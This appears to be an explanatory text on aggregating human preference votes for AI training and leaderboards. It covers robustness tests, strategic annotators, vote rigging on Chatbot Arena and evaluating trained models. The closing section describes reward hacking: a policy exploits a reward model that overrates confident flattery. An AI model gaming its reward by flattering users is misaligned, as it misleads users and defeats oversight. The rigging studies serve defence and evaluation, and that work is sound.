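| Remove annotators aged 40 and over | A's share against B rises from 52% to 60% |
| Remove annotators under 40 | A's share against B falls to 33% |
| Remove three of the eight who rank B, C, A | The Borda winner changes from B to A |

The example fails all of these tests. It would be more honest for a developer in this position to report a near-tie between A and B, say which choice settled it, and consider letting users decide. The developer shouldn't announce that the public prefers either one.

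Removing a group matters most when the groups disagree. Khalaf and colleagues measured disagreement between language groups on LMArena. For the five pairs of models that divided the groups most, two different groups, drawn in proportion to their size, preferred opposite models 42 to 47 per cent of the time. Some of those preferences were based on only a few votes.

The last row of the table is a small example of a harsher test, which looks for the fewest votes whose removal would change the winner. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast version for Bradley–Terry rankings. This version estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ranking to confirm the change. Any reversal it finds is therefore real, but it can miss others.

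| Data | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both of the Chatbot Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote changes a score in proportion to how unexpected the result is. If the fitted model gives one side a 95 per cent chance of winning, a loss lowers that side's score 19 times as strongly as a win raises it.

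The top two models were both versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference to users. The test is still useful because the developer can use it to find which votes to read. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because it used 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, but comparing only six models may also have contributed.

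### When voters misreport

All these checks assume that people vote honestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable voting rule that always chooses a single winner without using chance can ensure that voters never gain by misreporting their preferences. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* states their theorem more precisely, saying that if there are at least three alternatives, each of which can win, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule is a dictatorship. With only two alternatives, majority voting avoids the problem.

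Borda is easy to manipulate. In the running example, B wins with 108 points to A's 104 and C's 88. If five of the annotators who rank A, B, C report A, C, B instead, B falls to 103 points and A, their favourite, wins. After four have switched, A and B are tied, so the fifth can decide the result alone.

The other side can do the same. If all 31 annotators who rank A, B, C put B last, and all 21 who rank B, A, C put A last, C wins with 140 points to 83 and 77, even though all 52 of those annotators honestly rank C last. A sudden rise in ballots that put a leading response last is a warning sign but not proof, because some annotators may sincerely rank it last.

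*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in training a policy on annotators' comparisons. In a simple example, one annotator cares only about a response's first feature and the other only about its second. The method chooses the response with the highest total value.

| | Value to first annotator | Value to second annotator | Total |
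|---|---|---|---|
| Response V, honest answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Response W, honest answers | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Response V, first annotator lies | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response W, first annotator lies | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The first annotator lies by answering comparisons as if the second feature were as bad as the first is good. The policy then chooses W, which raises the first annotator's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and gives the second annotator nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can make an existing method by Zhong and colleagues perform almost arbitrarily badly. They also show that MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated.

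Completely preventing annotators from gaining by misreporting their preferences greatly lowers the average utility a method can guarantee. They prove that if honesty is always the best policy for each of $k$ annotators, the method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility, or 2.5 per cent with 40 annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that such a method must either follow one annotator or choose between two fixed responses. Following one annotator gives a bad result when everyone else dislikes that annotator's favourite, and choosing between two fixed responses does so when both are poor.

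They therefore accept a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median for each feature, so exaggerating has much less effect than it would on an average. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per annotator, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss of average utility is at most of order

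$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the possible policies.

For a language model with 4,096 features and 40 annotators, the first term of the bound is about 10, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. The proof also assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently, but more detailed answers are usually longer. The results are theoretical. A median also gives no extra weight to people who really do care more than others.

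Developers can also try to limit the damage from dishonest votes without making honesty each voter's best strategy. The proportional rule described earlier caps what any group can gain. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* estimates a correct ranking when up to 10 per cent of voters submit arbitrary ballots, even after seeing everyone else's. If everyone ranks all the alternatives, the error depends on the share of corrupt votes and the noise in honest ones, but not on the number of alternatives. The guarantee needs many voters. With 10 alternatives and 5 per cent corruption, the formula gives about 40,000, before constants and logarithmic factors.

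It also requires honest voters to follow the Mallows model, and the running example's annotators clearly don't. When honest people disagree about values, a small group with unusual rankings could be conspirators or an honest minority, so a rule designed to resist conspirators could also silence the minority.

How much strategic voting matters depends on who is voting. Contractors who know neither the voting rule nor the other options have little reason to lie, and carelessness is probably a bigger risk. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10 per cent of leaderboard votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. People who vote on a company's published rules, or on which company's model is best, have more reason to vote strategically.

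### Duplicate accounts and coordinated votes

One person with several accounts can manipulate the result in ways that would otherwise take a coalition. Five false accounts that prefer B to A would reverse the 52 to 48 majority for A, and the bootstrap wouldn't reveal them because it would count them as five people. Language models make such accounts easier to run.

Public leaderboards are an obvious target for vote rigging because a high rank is good publicity. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this offline with about 1.7 million past votes, to avoid contaminating the real ranking. They found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. In one demonstration, a larger campaign moved a small Microsoft model up 15 places. The site hides the models' names until people have voted, but this was not enough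 to prevent rigging. Votes on other models can also change a model's rank, because the Bradley–Terry fit links all the scores.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reported a similar result from another offline simulation, in which roughly a thousand votes changed the ranking. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences that make such attacks much more expensive, including logins and tests to keep out bots. The two studies show that the leaderboard was vulnerable, but not that anyone had rigged it.

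Companies can also gain an advantage without false votes. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Singh and co-authors found that private testing on Chatbot Arena let large developers report only their best-performing versions. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the best score will be about 8 points too high on average, roughly the gap between 11th and 17th place in Neuhof and Benjamini's table. Scoring the chosen version only on new votes would remove this bias.

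A developer running a private survey can verify that each account belongs to a different person and limit how often each one votes. The developer can also look for groups of accounts that joined together or gave nearly identical answers, then recompute the winner without each group. If the winner changes, someone should investigate those accounts before using the result. Similar answers alone aren't a good reason to exclude people, since members of a real community may agree.

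### Testing the trained model

The final check is to show the trained model's answers to people whose votes were not used in training. These people should come from the population the developer chose at the start, and the prompts should also be new. Each person compares the model's answer with an alternative. The two answers appear in random order, and the person isn't told which is which.

Splitting the data by vote is a weaker test than splitting it by person, because one person's votes can end up on both sides of the split. Khalaf and colleagues held out a fifth of LMArena's votes, but they couldn't split by person because the dataset identified voters only by the language of their prompts.

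Suppose the developer chose response B and trained a model to answer similar requests the same way. Based on the original votes, the developer would expect people to prefer the model's answers to refusals by 60 to 40. With 600 new people, the standard error is 2 points, so a result of 52 to 48 would clearly contradict that prediction. The developer can find out why by asking the same people to compare the original responses B and C. If they prefer B by 60 to 40, the problem is in the training. If they split 52 to 48 again, the first sample was probably unrepresentative.

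The test has to match the aim of the aggregation. In the earlier feedback example, 60 per cent of people want blunt answers and 40 per cent want gentle ones. Against a model that is always gentle, a model that is always blunt has a win rate of 60 per cent. A model that is blunt 60 per cent of the time has a win rate of only 56 per cent, even though it does what a developer who wanted proportional shares intended. That developer should measure how often each kind of answer appears and how satisfied each group is, as well as the overall win rate.

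This test is needed even when the reward model is good, partly because the policy also depends on the starting model, as Halpern and colleagues note. Suppose the reward model correctly scores A 0.08 higher than B, but the starting model gives B nine times out of ten. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the trained model still gives A only 11 per cent of the time.

Another reason is that training favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose all answers deserve the same score, but the reward model gives an extra point to confident flattery, which makes up one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers. A test on 1,000 of those answers would contain no flattery 90 per cent of the time, so the reward model would probably pass. But with $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the trained policy produces it 69 per cent of the time.

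People who read the trained model's own answers would notice this almost immediately. The developer can add the readers' comparisons of these answers to the reward model's data and train again, but the new policy needs its own test because it may exploit a different error in the reward model.
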